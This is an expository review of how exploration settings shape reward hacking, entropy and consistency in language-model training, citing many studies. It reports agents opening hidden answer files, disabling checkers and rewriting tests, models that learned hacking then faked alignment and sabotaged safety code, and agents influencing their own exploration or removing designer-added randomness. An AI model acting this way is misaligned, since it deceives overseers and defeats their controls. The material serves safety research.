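### Finding a hack by remembering past attempts

An agent can also discover a hack after training, without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and gave agents access to a simulated file system. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. A hidden file contained the answer.

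The agents often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again. The experiment covered 20 ten-game sessions each for GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

The repetition doesn't prove that one hack causes the next. Suppose half of the sessions have an agent that opens the file in 90% of games and half have one that never opens it. The overall rate is 45%, but the rate after a first hack is 90%, even though the first hack didn't affect later behavior. But remembering where the answer is would make repetition easier, so a causal effect is plausible.

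The researchers counted opening the hidden file as a hack whether or not the agent used the answer. A directed explorer that opens every unfamiliar file would therefore get a high hacking rate even if it then solved the puzzle honestly. Designers may want to prohibit both opening the file and using the answer, but only using the answer gives the agent a false success.

Roth and colleagues found that agents generally hacked more as games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses. Instructions that explicitly forbade hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. *SimHack* found a similar effect of difficulty in training, but the agents in Roth and colleagues' study were responding to their situation, and no reward was changing their policy.

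### When exploration breaks a hack

Exploration can lead an agent to abandon a reward hack if a better-scoring option exists. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries. The proxy reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how highly the search engine ranked relevant documents. The original queries already scored about 0.66, and many reasonable rewrites scored worse, so models tended to hack the reward by copying the query unchanged.

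The researchers changed the prompt to encourage rewriting and, in one version, subtracted 0.02 from the reward for an exact copy:

| Training condition | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting, plus penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the prompt. The penalty made copying even rarer but slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be. Although Wang and colleagues call the approach "forced exploration", it steers the model away from one hack that the designers already know about, without adding randomness or a general bonus for novelty.

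This hack was also unusually easy to break because it earned only a mediocre proxy reward. A model that kept trying rewrites could find some that scored higher, and training then reinforced them. A coding agent that rewrites its tests already earns full reward, so no amount of exploration will find anything that scores higher.

A penalty for hacking can make a hack earn less than an honest solution. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted up to 0.75 from the reward for cheating on their puzzle, which brought hacking below 20% while the model's true reward kept improving. But a hack that earns 0.25 still earns more than a failure that earns 0. In a group with one hack and 15 failures, the hack's advantage is still 3.9 if nothing else affects the reward, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which the penalty also shrinks. The penalty helps most when an honest solution appears in the same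 group, and exploration can help find one.

Some evidence suggests that randomness itself limits hacking during training. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a text-to-speech model that learned to hack its reward by cutting its recordings short. Hacking was much more likely at lower values of the reward temperature, a setting that controlled how strongly training favored the highest-scoring outputs. Starting the temperature at 1 and gradually lowering it reduced hacking, but the developers also changed the learning rate, so the benefit may not come from the temperature alone. The hack was also probably easy to find at any temperature, so extra randomness would have done little to help the model find it.

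After training, randomness can make a model use a hack it has already learned less often. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always picked the most likely token and 85.0% of the time when it sampled at temperature 1. The other 15% of attempts may include failed answers as well as real solutions, because both count as not hacking. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, the rates were almost the same, at 60.7% and 60.0%.

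The two models also hacked in different ways. The larger one nearly always disabled the checker, and the smaller one changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues think that imitating examples had concentrated the larger model's probability on one stereotyped response, which sampling could disrupt. At a temperature of 1, both models still hacked in most of their attempts.

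### How models game rewards for diversity

Many developers reward diversity because it makes models better at hard tasks. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematics model extra reward when its answer to a problem differed in wording or equations from its other answers to the same problem. Rewarding both kinds of difference produced an average score of 43.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that encouraged exploration in a simpler way. On tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 55.2 to 58.8.

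These gains depended on giving the bonus only for correct answers. When wrong answers could also earn it, the model wrote extremely long responses, which earned more of the bonus, and its accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the responses from growing but did not restore accuracy.

GRPO helps explain why even a small bonus can do this. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and their diversity bonuses range from 0 to 0.05. Since only the bonuses distinguish the answers, GRPO gives them the same advantages as it would if the bonuses ranged from 0 to 1. The model then learns to vary its answers on problems it can't solve.

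Hu and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof offers little protection in practice, because the bonus for a finished answer is proportional to its diversity. If wrong answers can earn the bonus, a varied wrong answer scores higher than a less varied one.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers works well in mathematics because the checker compares the result with a known solution. The same rule could encourage reward hacking when the checker is a hackable proxy. If the checker accepts a program that rewrites its own tests, that program counts as correct, and the bonus rewards the model for finding different ways to cheat.

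Diversity also helps agents that act over many steps. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let an agent work in four copies of a simulated world at once and rewarded it for not repeating actions or situations. A model with 7 billion parameters completed 98.2% of household tasks and 61.4% of science tasks, compared with 91.6% and 47.5% for the strongest earlier method. That method worked in only one copy at a time, so the diversity reward may account for only part of the difference.

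The agent in *DPEPO* sampled at a temperature of only 0.4 during training and got its variety from what it had learned to try in the different copies. Zhang and colleagues note that repeated attempts by ordinary agents tend to converge on similar actions even when their outputs have higher entropy. A designer can therefore get broad exploration with little randomness. The study didn't measure reward hacking, and its tasks gave the main reward only for reaching a real goal state.

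*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses ideas from curiosity research to reduce reward hacking in best-of-n sampling by making the choice among the answers more pessimistic. Novelty can thus be a warning that the proxy may be unreliable, as well as a reason to explore.

### The closest test of temperature alone

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, come closest to testing a single exploration setting. They trained a coding model by rewarding it for being certain of its own answers, without checking its programs. Two of their four rewards favor low entropy, which is the opposite of what an entropy bonus does.

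The model learned to game all four. Its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, and it became more certain of both correct and incorrect programs. Training with real tests as the reward did not cause this collapse, whether the model produced 8, 12 or 16 rollouts per problem.

The researchers then varied the training temperature and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy at the end of training was lower at the higher temperature for every reward:

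| What the reward measured | Final accuracy, temperature 0.8 | Final accuracy, temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even draw over tokens | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Low entropy at each token | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Probability of the tokens chosen | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 13.4% | 11.8% |

The differences are small for a test of 279 problems, but all four go in the same direction. With two of the rewards, accuracy peaked slightly higher at temperature 1.2 before it declined. Jin and colleagues still recommend a high temperature for anyone who uses such rewards briefly at the start of training. More randomness did not prevent the gaming over longer runs.

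A penalty for straying from the original model helped somewhat more. With two of the rewards, it gave the best final accuracy of any setting tested, 14.2% and 14.1%. This modestly supports the view that staying close to a reference policy protects better than random variation does.

The hack in this experiment was always easy to find, because a model can shorten its answers a little at a time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a higher temperature helps a model discover a loophole it would otherwise miss. No study has isolated that effect. *SimHack* varied the number of rollouts at one temperature, while *Countdown-Code* varied the temperature only after training.

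Researchers could test this directly by training the same model on the same hackable tasks, with the same number of rollouts, and changing only the temperature, the entropy bonus or the novelty bonus. They would need many repeats, because runs with identical recipes can start hacking at very different points in training. They would also need to record true reward, since a very random model might hack less only because it fails more often.

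### Exploring motives as well as actions

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) think the debate overlooks a second kind of exploration. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, they argue that training explores a model's motives as well as its actions. They use "motives" to mean patterns inside the model that stay fairly stable across situations and help determine its behavior. They don't claim that models have humanlike feelings or desires.

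The reward depends on a model's actions and largely doesn't determine its motives. One model might rewrite the tests because it thinks that is the assignment, while another might do it to cheat. Both earn the same reward, but they may behave very differently on other tasks.

*Countdown-Code* offers some evidence that training on one hack makes a model more likely to exploit proxies in general. After training on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% to 38%. On the puzzle it had disabled the checker, but on the programming problems it wrote the expected answers into its programs.

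Riché and colleagues want designers to influence which motives a model tries out during training. Their main reason is that changing the motive behind an action need not reduce the reward, so training creates less pressure to undo the change than to get around a block on a high-reward hack. Training favors any way around such a block, including deceiving the designers. The researchers also expect developers to neglect motives but to improve the exploration of actions anyway, because that makes models more capable.

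The best-known method of this kind is inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable or even wanted, then remove the instruction after training. They hope the model will learn to hack when asked without seeing itself as a cheater.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) supplied much of the evidence for this approach. Learning to hack coding tasks in training led the Claude models in the study to pretend to share their developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. With inoculation prompts, the models behaved much the same in training, but the hacking had less effect on their behavior elsewhere.

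*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simpler environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Hacking again increased misalignment on other tests. Inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment, as did training in environments without the loophole. The researchers also sought the same protection by first training the model on documents written to implant a suitable belief. The model appeared to hold the belief when tested, but hacking still made it more misaligned. A model's statements about its outlook may therefore be a poor guide to the motives that training reinforces.

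Inoculation prompting makes a model explore reward hacks more, so it would be a poor way to keep the model from discovering them. If the prompt raises the chance of a hack from 0.1% to 50%, the hack appears in practically every batch of 16 attempts rather than in 1.6% of batches. The designer accepts more hacking during training to get better behavior afterwards.

Inoculation prompting can make the model worse at its task. When Khalifa and colleagues tried it on their puzzle, hacking almost disappeared once they removed the instruction, but the model's true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly. Penalizing hacking or removing the cheating examples beforehand preserved more of the model's ability to solve the puzzle.

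Another risk is that the bad behavior remains but is hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common interventions, misalignment can still appear when the context contains certain triggers. An inoculated model has learned to hack when given a particular instruction, so a similar instruction from a user might bring the hacking back.

Riché and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of exploring motives from the effect of exploring actions. A model might also learn to describe its motives as benign while other motives drive its behavior. And a model that understood its training might control what it explores to influence the result. They point to a demonstration in which a model produced high-reward rollouts that also expressed the motives it preferred, so that training would reinforce both.

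## Whether added randomness makes behavior erratic

An agent that still makes random choices after training can behave differently each time it runs. If it does something harmful in 0.1% of runs, it will do so about ten times in 10,000 runs of the same task. A deterministic agent that starts every run in exactly the same situation will either always do it or never do it. Directed exploration and steep discounting need no randomness, so the objection that randomness makes behavior erratic applies mainly to random exploration.

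Rare random failures are hard to catch in testing. If an agent fails at random in 0.1% of its runs on a task, testers have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in 100 runs, and they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A deterministic agent's failure shows up in a single run, as long as the testers think of the right task. Consistency scores can also hide rare failures. The score that Rabanser and colleagues use is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, and it gives the random agent 0.996 out of 1.

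### Scattered and shared failures

Developers often run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose 10,000 copies meet the same unfamiliar situation, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Copies that choose at random fail independently. Deterministic copies all do the same thing, so for them 0.1% is the chance that every copy fails:

| | Random copies | Deterministic copies |
|---|---|---|
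| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 100 failures | practically zero | 0.1% |

Whether it is safer for copies of an agent to act randomly or identically depends on how the harm from their failures adds up. If each failure spoils one customer's order, the average loss is the same either way, but randomness makes it easier to budget for. If the danger is that all the copies sell the same shares at once, randomness is much safer. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, randomness makes a catastrophe almost certain.

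Errors are easier to correct when they are independent. If three copies of an agent each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If the copies always make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 1% of the time.

Real copies of a random agent fall between these extremes because they share the same training. They might fail 0.1% of the time on most tasks but 90% of the time on one that exposes a flaw they share.

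### How much models vary between repeats

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is inconsistent. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from the typical one. The researchers calculated the share of error that comes from variance. This share is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose errors all come from inconsistency.

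The share of error that was inconsistent rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise, although harder questions do take longer. Longer attempts at the same question also had a larger share of inconsistent error than shorter ones, even though accuracy was similar. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear.

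A larger share of error from variance doesn't necessarily mean more erratic behavior. If a model's error falls from 0.20 to 0.04 while its variance falls from 0.05 to 0.03, variance's share of the error rises from 25% to 75%, even though the model has become steadier. The models also date from 2025.

The tasks had clear right answers and left little room for a flawed proxy, so the study doesn't show how often agents consistently pursue the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors from badly specified rewards will dominate as models become more capable. Randomness might help with those errors by keeping an agent from repeating the same mistake, but it would probably make things worse on tasks where the mistakes are already inconsistent.

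The researchers also averaged several answers from one model, o4-mini. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't reset the world and try again.

Newer models are steadier, at least on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The researchers estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four versions:

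| Model | One try | All 4 tries at one question | All 16 tries at four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. Most of this drop comes from requiring success on all four versions. When the models only had to answer one question correctly four times, they scored 94% to 98%. Chance made almost no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's results.

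If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The best models do much better because their failures cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 had trouble with the same version, so buying agents from several companies doesn't guarantee independent failures.

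The study used only questions that some model had already failed, so failures were more common than they would be on ordinary simple tasks. It also ran each model at its default sampling settings, so the results can't show what a higher temperature would do.

### Temperature and refusals

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested the effect of temperature on a safety behavior. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how often the five responses to a request did not all get the same label:

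| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

About half of the increase occurs between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so even a little randomness makes refusals noticeably less consistent. This doesn't necessarily mean the models became more harmful, since they complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. However, Larsen suggests that some of those responses may have been too incoherent to help anyone.

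Temperature 0 did not make the models fully deterministic. Llama gave exactly the same text all five times for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which can change a token when two candidates have nearly equal scores. The labeling model also sometimes gave identical responses different labels, which accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 inconsistent cases at temperature 0.

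In a closer analysis of Llama, responses varied most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the right response is less clear, and least for requests about self-harm. This kind of difference follows from the softmax formula. Suppose a model makes a single choice between refusing and complying. If refusing scores 2 points higher, the model complies 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.1% of the time at 0.3. If refusing scores 10 points higher, it complies only 0.005% of the time even at temperature 1. Designers who want a random agent can therefore make it follow its most important rules more reliably by training it to score following them far above breaking them.

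Developers need to test the agent at the temperature they will use. For Llama, a single response matched the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

### Entropy collapse

Temperature alone doesn't determine how random an agent will be, because training changes the scores that the temperature applies to. During reinforcement learning, a language model's entropy often falls until the model gives nearly the same response to a prompt every time, which researchers call entropy collapse.

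In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first version, average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In a choice between two tokens, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. Training did not crash, but the model's attempts became so similar that they earned similar rewards, and learning stalled.

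The basic cause of collapse is a feedback loop. Training makes successful choices more likely, so the model samples them more often and training reinforces them again. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens from better-than-average attempts mainly caused the collapse. Narrow training data made it worse, as did making more updates from each batch of attempts under the usual limits on the size of an update.

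Many training methods also use clipping, which means they stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20% since the model produced the current batch of outputs. A token with a probability of 50% can then rise to about 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, so good but unlikely choices gain probability slowly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping can change entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are, even if the rewards are random. Limiting increases in probability lowers entropy, while limiting decreases raises it. The paper's explanation relies on a few tokens having most of the probability, as is typical in language models.

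*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gives a theorem predicting that entropy falls on average during training, even when every sample earns a reward of −1, which might seem likely to push the model away from the answers it gives most often. So designers can't expect an agent to stay as random as it was when training began.

A collapse can also damage the model's abilities. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models trained to imitate worked examples for different lengths of time before reinforcement learning. One model with too much imitation training became less likely to solve a problem at least once in ten tries, falling from 53% to 18% between steps 50 and 200. A model with less imitation training improved from 75% to a peak of 82%.

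Entropy collapse makes behavior more repeatable, but not necessarily safer. Jin and colleagues found that it accompanied overconfidence. Training raised the probabilities the model gave to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. Such an agent may repeat a mistake without sign of doubt, and it has less reason to ask before doing something irreversible. It also loses the protection against reward errors that Eysenbach and Levine proved for policies that keep their entropy high.

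Raising the temperature after training is a crude remedy because it can restore a reasonable alternative in one place while making nonsense more likely in others. In the two-token example, a temperature of 1.43 would bring the less likely token back up from 1.3% to 4.7%. But the same temperature would also make a token that had been a millionth as likely as the leading one about 64 times more likely relative to it.

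### Keeping entropy steady

Verma tried several ways to stop the search agent's entropy from collapsing:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| Large entropy bonus | Exploded, and the output became noise |
| Smaller entropy bonus | Never settled at a stable level |
| Higher limit on increases in probability | Collapsed later |
| Clip-Cov | Eased from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750 |

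Clip-Cov identifies tokens that are already likely and that training is about to make more likely. For each token, it multiplies how far the token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. It then blocks updates on a tiny fraction of the tokens with high products, about 2 in 10,000 in this run. The other tokens train normally, so the method needs no entropy bonus.

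This was the only version in which entropy neither collapsed nor exploded, but Verma acknowledges that the method doesn't hold entropy at a target. Entropy settled at nearly four times the first run's starting value, though it was still falling. The last version also used a different reward, so Clip-Cov may not account for the whole improvement.

The agent's performance was unstable even though its entropy was stable. It answered 66.7% of trivia questions correctly at step 750, but that test had only about 36 questions. It scored 55.6% and 44.0% on two 500-question tests, and the quality of its answers declined later in training.

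A fixed entropy bonus pulls a language model towards its many wrong tokens. Shen proves a limit on how much performance this can cost, but the limit grows with the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, a single best answer of 1,000 tokens and a bonus weight of 0.001, the bonus's contribution to the limit is

0.001 × 1,000 × ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5

A guarantee that the model will lose no more than 11.5 is worthless if a correct answer earns 1. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. In another test, a fixed bonus kept a language model's entropy stable at first, but the entropy began to swing widely after step 200.

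The right weight for an entropy bonus also varies between projects. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that the bonus's effect was highly sensitive to both its weight and the training data.

A bonus that adjusts itself works better. Jin and colleagues tested one that turns on when entropy is below a target, growing slightly stronger at each step, and turns off when entropy is above it, while its strength falls. They set the target at the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. The trained model was also more accurate on a mathematics competition than one trained without the bonus. So designers can hold average entropy near a chosen level without reducing accuracy, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics.

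Shen's own method also adjusts the bonus automatically, but it measures entropy only over the model's more likely tokens. This encourages the model to choose among plausible continuations without rewarding it for considering the rest of the vocabulary. On mathematics tests, it consistently beat the methods Shen compared it with.

### Entropy explosion

Entropy can also rise out of control, as it did with Verma's large bonus, until the model spreads its probability too widely to produce coherent answers. This can happen even without an entropy bonus.

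In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models with settings they knew led to collapse. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

To test whether entropy played a causal role, the researchers estimated how each token's update would change entropy. Roughly, an update raises entropy if it makes an unlikely token more likely or a likely one less likely. When the researchers blocked the updates with the largest predicted increases, training stayed stable for as long as they ran it. When they also blocked the updates with the largest predicted decreases, the reward collapsed sooner than with no blocking. For one model learning mathematics, it collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500.

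This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the updates and saw the outcome change in both directions. But they deliberately chose unstable settings and made four updates from each batch of attempts, so the results don't show how common such explosions are.

The remedies for entropy collapse and entropy explosion have opposite effects, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Blocking updates that raise entropy, for example, would probably have made Verma's first run collapse faster. The same setting can also have different effects in different projects. Raising the limit on increases in probability only delayed the fall in entropy for Verma, but it made entropy rise in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. Designers therefore need to monitor entropy throughout training rather than rely on a setting that worked for someone else.

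### Random wording and repeated plans

Controlling entropy doesn't guarantee varied plans, because developers usually measure it token by token. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers that use the quadratic formula can look diverse because their steps are worded differently, while an answer that factors the equation uses a different method.

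An agent with high entropy may phrase its plans differently each time but make the same mistake in all of them. An agent with low entropy may still be unpredictable if its few random choices decide the whole plan, such as whether to delete a folder or archive it.

Hu and colleagues reward variety in plans directly. A second model groups the attempts at a problem by their overall strategy, and training gives each attempt a weight of

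1 ÷ (number of attempts with the same strategy)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a model solves the equation four times with the formula and once by factoring, and fails three times with other methods. At α = 1, the factoring solution gets four times the weight of each solution that uses the formula. In tests on mathematics, physics and medicine, this generally increased the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, without making single attempts less accurate.

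Like other rewards for diversity, this one can backfire if the check is hackable. The first successful hack would be rare, so training would reinforce it more strongly than ordinary solutions.

### Agents that can change their own exploration rate

Designers also have to consider whether an agent can change its own exploration rate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small simulated environments for studying safety problems, includes a simple test of this. In the "whisky and gold" environment, an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the gold. It can earn 5 more by drinking whisky on the way, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves at random most of the time.

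A simplified version shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose the whisky is one step ahead, the gold is five steps beyond it, and walking around the whisky takes two extra steps. A sober agent that goes around reaches the gold in eight steps and scores 42. If an agent drinks the whisky and half of its random moves then go backwards, it advances an average of only 0.1 steps per move, so it needs about 50 moves to cover the last five steps and scores about 4.

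Whether the agent learns to avoid the whisky depends on how it updates its value estimates. Sarsa accounts for the wandering, so it values the whisky route at about 4. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, so it values that route at 49, higher than the safe one. The same assumption helped with interruptions by keeping the robot from learning to avoid shutdown.

A capable agent might instead try to become less random. In the earlier example with options worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0, an agent at temperature 1 gets an average proxy reward of 0.76. If it could set its own temperature to zero, it would get 1.0 every time. An agent that optimizes only for proxy reward therefore has an incentive to remove the randomness its designers added to restrain it.

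An agent whose goal includes an entropy bonus has less reason to switch from a random policy to a greedy one. With a bonus weight of 1, its random policy scores 1.78 in reward and entropy combined, while the greedy policy scores 1.0. But the agent would also have a reason to resist if its designers later wanted to make it less random.

For a finished model, designers can keep the temperature setting in software that the agent has no permission to edit. Training is harder to protect this way. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models may be able to influence their own exploration while they learn.

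## Whether findings about people carry over to AI agents

Psychiatrists measure how much a patient explores with the same equations engineers use to build agents that explore, so findings about people suggest predictions about agents. For example, if a high temperature (more random choice) lowers the winnings of people with ADHD, it might lower an agent's winnings too. Researchers have tested few of these predictions directly, and the results are mixed.

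### The same equations, used in opposite directions

A psychiatric researcher observes choices and infers the parameters behind them, while an engineer sets the parameters and observes the choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, took the psychiatric approach with both people and language models. They fitted this formula to choices among slot machines:

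P(a) = softmax((Q(a) + φσ(a) + ρR(a)) / τ)

Q, σ and τ are again estimated value, uncertainty and temperature, and φ is the weight of the information bonus. The new term, ρR(a), represents the urge to repeat a choice, where R(a) is 1 for the machine played last and 0 for the others. For people in a game with four machines, τ was about 6 points, φ about 0.87 and ρ about 5.4 points. A person with these values who chooses between two machines that look equally good and equally uncertain picks the one played last about 71% of the time. The information bonus cancels out the urge to repeat if the other machine is about 6 points more uncertain.

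As in studies of people, a fitted temperature doesn't show what produces the behavior. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to simple algorithms whose workings they knew. One always takes the option with the highest sum of estimated value and information bonus, so its choices include no random noise. Yet its fitted temperature rose when the researchers increased the bonus, which means that a large information bonus can look like randomness.

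A language model's sampling temperature also differs from the τ in this formula, because it acts on tokens while τ acts on plans. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to archiving a folder, spread evenly over fifty different opening words, and a 10% probability to deleting it, always with the same opening word. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely opening word, so it always deletes the folder, even though that is the less likely plan. At temperature 1, it deletes the folder 10% of the time.

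Engineers can avoid this problem by applying the parameters to whole options. *BioLLMAgent* (2026) does this by combining a psychiatric learning model with a language model. The learning model estimates each option's value from experience, the language model contributes a strategy in words, and a weighted average of the two sets of values determines the choice.

People also have protections that aren't in the equations. Someone who acts impulsively may get tired, hurt or frightened, and friends or colleagues may step in. An agent has no body to slow it down, and its developers may run thousands of copies at once. Even if a setting had the same effect on an agent's choices as on a person's, the consequences could be very different.

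### Language models in games made for people

Zhang and colleagues compared the models with 45 people in a two-machine game and 31 people in the four-machine game, where the payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. In the simpler game, basic models chose more randomly than people and were less likely to pick the machine with the less certain payoff. Reasoning before each choice generally made their choices less random and more directed. With its reasoning set high, OpenAI's o3-mini chose less randomly than people and explored more deliberately.

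Reasoning helped less in the four-machine game. Basic versions of Gemini and DeepSeek still tended to avoid the machines they knew least about. People adapted best to the changing payoffs, although some reasoning models came close. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) surveys similar experiments, most of which found weaknesses in how models explore. One experiment found that building a classical exploration algorithm into a language model can work much better than relying on prompts.

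Slot machines test only a narrow kind of exploration. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Only 3,452 of about 260,000 possible pairs produce anything. Good players look for elements that open up many further combinations, a strategy the researchers call empowerment. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. These were the average numbers of elements found in up to 500 tries:

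| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows how quickly a comparison with people can become outdated.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the models repeat themselves less and find moderately more elements. But most of their new combinations failed, and they were no more likely to favor elements with many uses. Randomness also becomes less useful as the game goes on. The four starting elements form 10 pairs, all of which work, whereas 42 elements form 903 pairs, most of which don't.

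Pan and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for an explanation. Signals related to its choices and to uncertainty were strongest in the first two layers of the network, but those related to empowerment peaked at layer 72. The researchers concluded that the model tends to choose before it has computed which elements would be most useful. When they switched off the feature most closely related to empowerment, the model relied on empowerment even less. Strengthening such features did not improve its play.

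### When agents explore too little

An agent that explores too little may act on assumptions it could easily have checked. *Look Before You Leap* calls this premature exploitation. Its researchers gave agents up to 100 steps to explore simulated worlds without a task, then measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they had found. Each agent's notes then went to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which tried to complete tasks there:

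| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in task success with its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Shallow exploration was worse than no exploration, probably because incomplete notes misled the model that relied on them. Ordinary training on tasks also made Qwen3-4B explore less, so designers can't assume that an agent will learn to explore as it gets better at its tasks.

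Alternating task training with training that rewarded discoveries improved exploration. Qwen3-4B's task success rate was 73.9% with task training alone. It rose to 77.2% with both kinds of training, and to 79.5% when the model also explored before starting a task. In failed attempts, agents given both kinds of training repeated actions 24.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for agents trained only on tasks. They also recovered from 20.1% of their errors, while agents trained only on tasks recovered from none.

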